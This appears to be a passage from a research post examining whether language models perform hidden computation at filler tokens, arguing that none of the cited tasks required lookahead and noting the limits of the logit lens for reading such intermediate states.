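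Their account doesn't easily explain the large gains with filler after the question. A shift that is nearly the same for every problem wouldn't explain why copying the dots from the Kierkegaard question moves the answer to the Mozart question towards 138. And no one has shown that changing activations in the first layer can double a model's accuracy on systems of equations.

### Did any of the tasks require lookahead?

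None of the tasks used to measure what happens at the filler tokens involves choosing between actions or predicting their results. Adding two atomic numbers takes two lookups and a sum. The equations take several steps in order, but the definitions fix each step, so a model that represents 79 while computing 129 isn't looking ahead, and neither were the looped networks that followed a chain of links. Multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables don't require looking ahead either.

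Competition mathematics comes closest to an exception, because a solver may have to consider where an approach will lead before trying it. But Shi and colleagues placed their filler tokens before the question, so the model could not have used them to explore the problem.

A better test would be a short game like the one in the parallel search example, with filler tokens before the answer and no written reasoning. Researchers could then look for representations of the outcomes of particular move sequences at the filler tokens.

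The logit lens might miss a value such as "after B and y, the second move wins", which doesn't correspond to a single word or number. Brauer and colleagues point out that the lens reads a state only through the model's vocabulary, so it works best for values that do.
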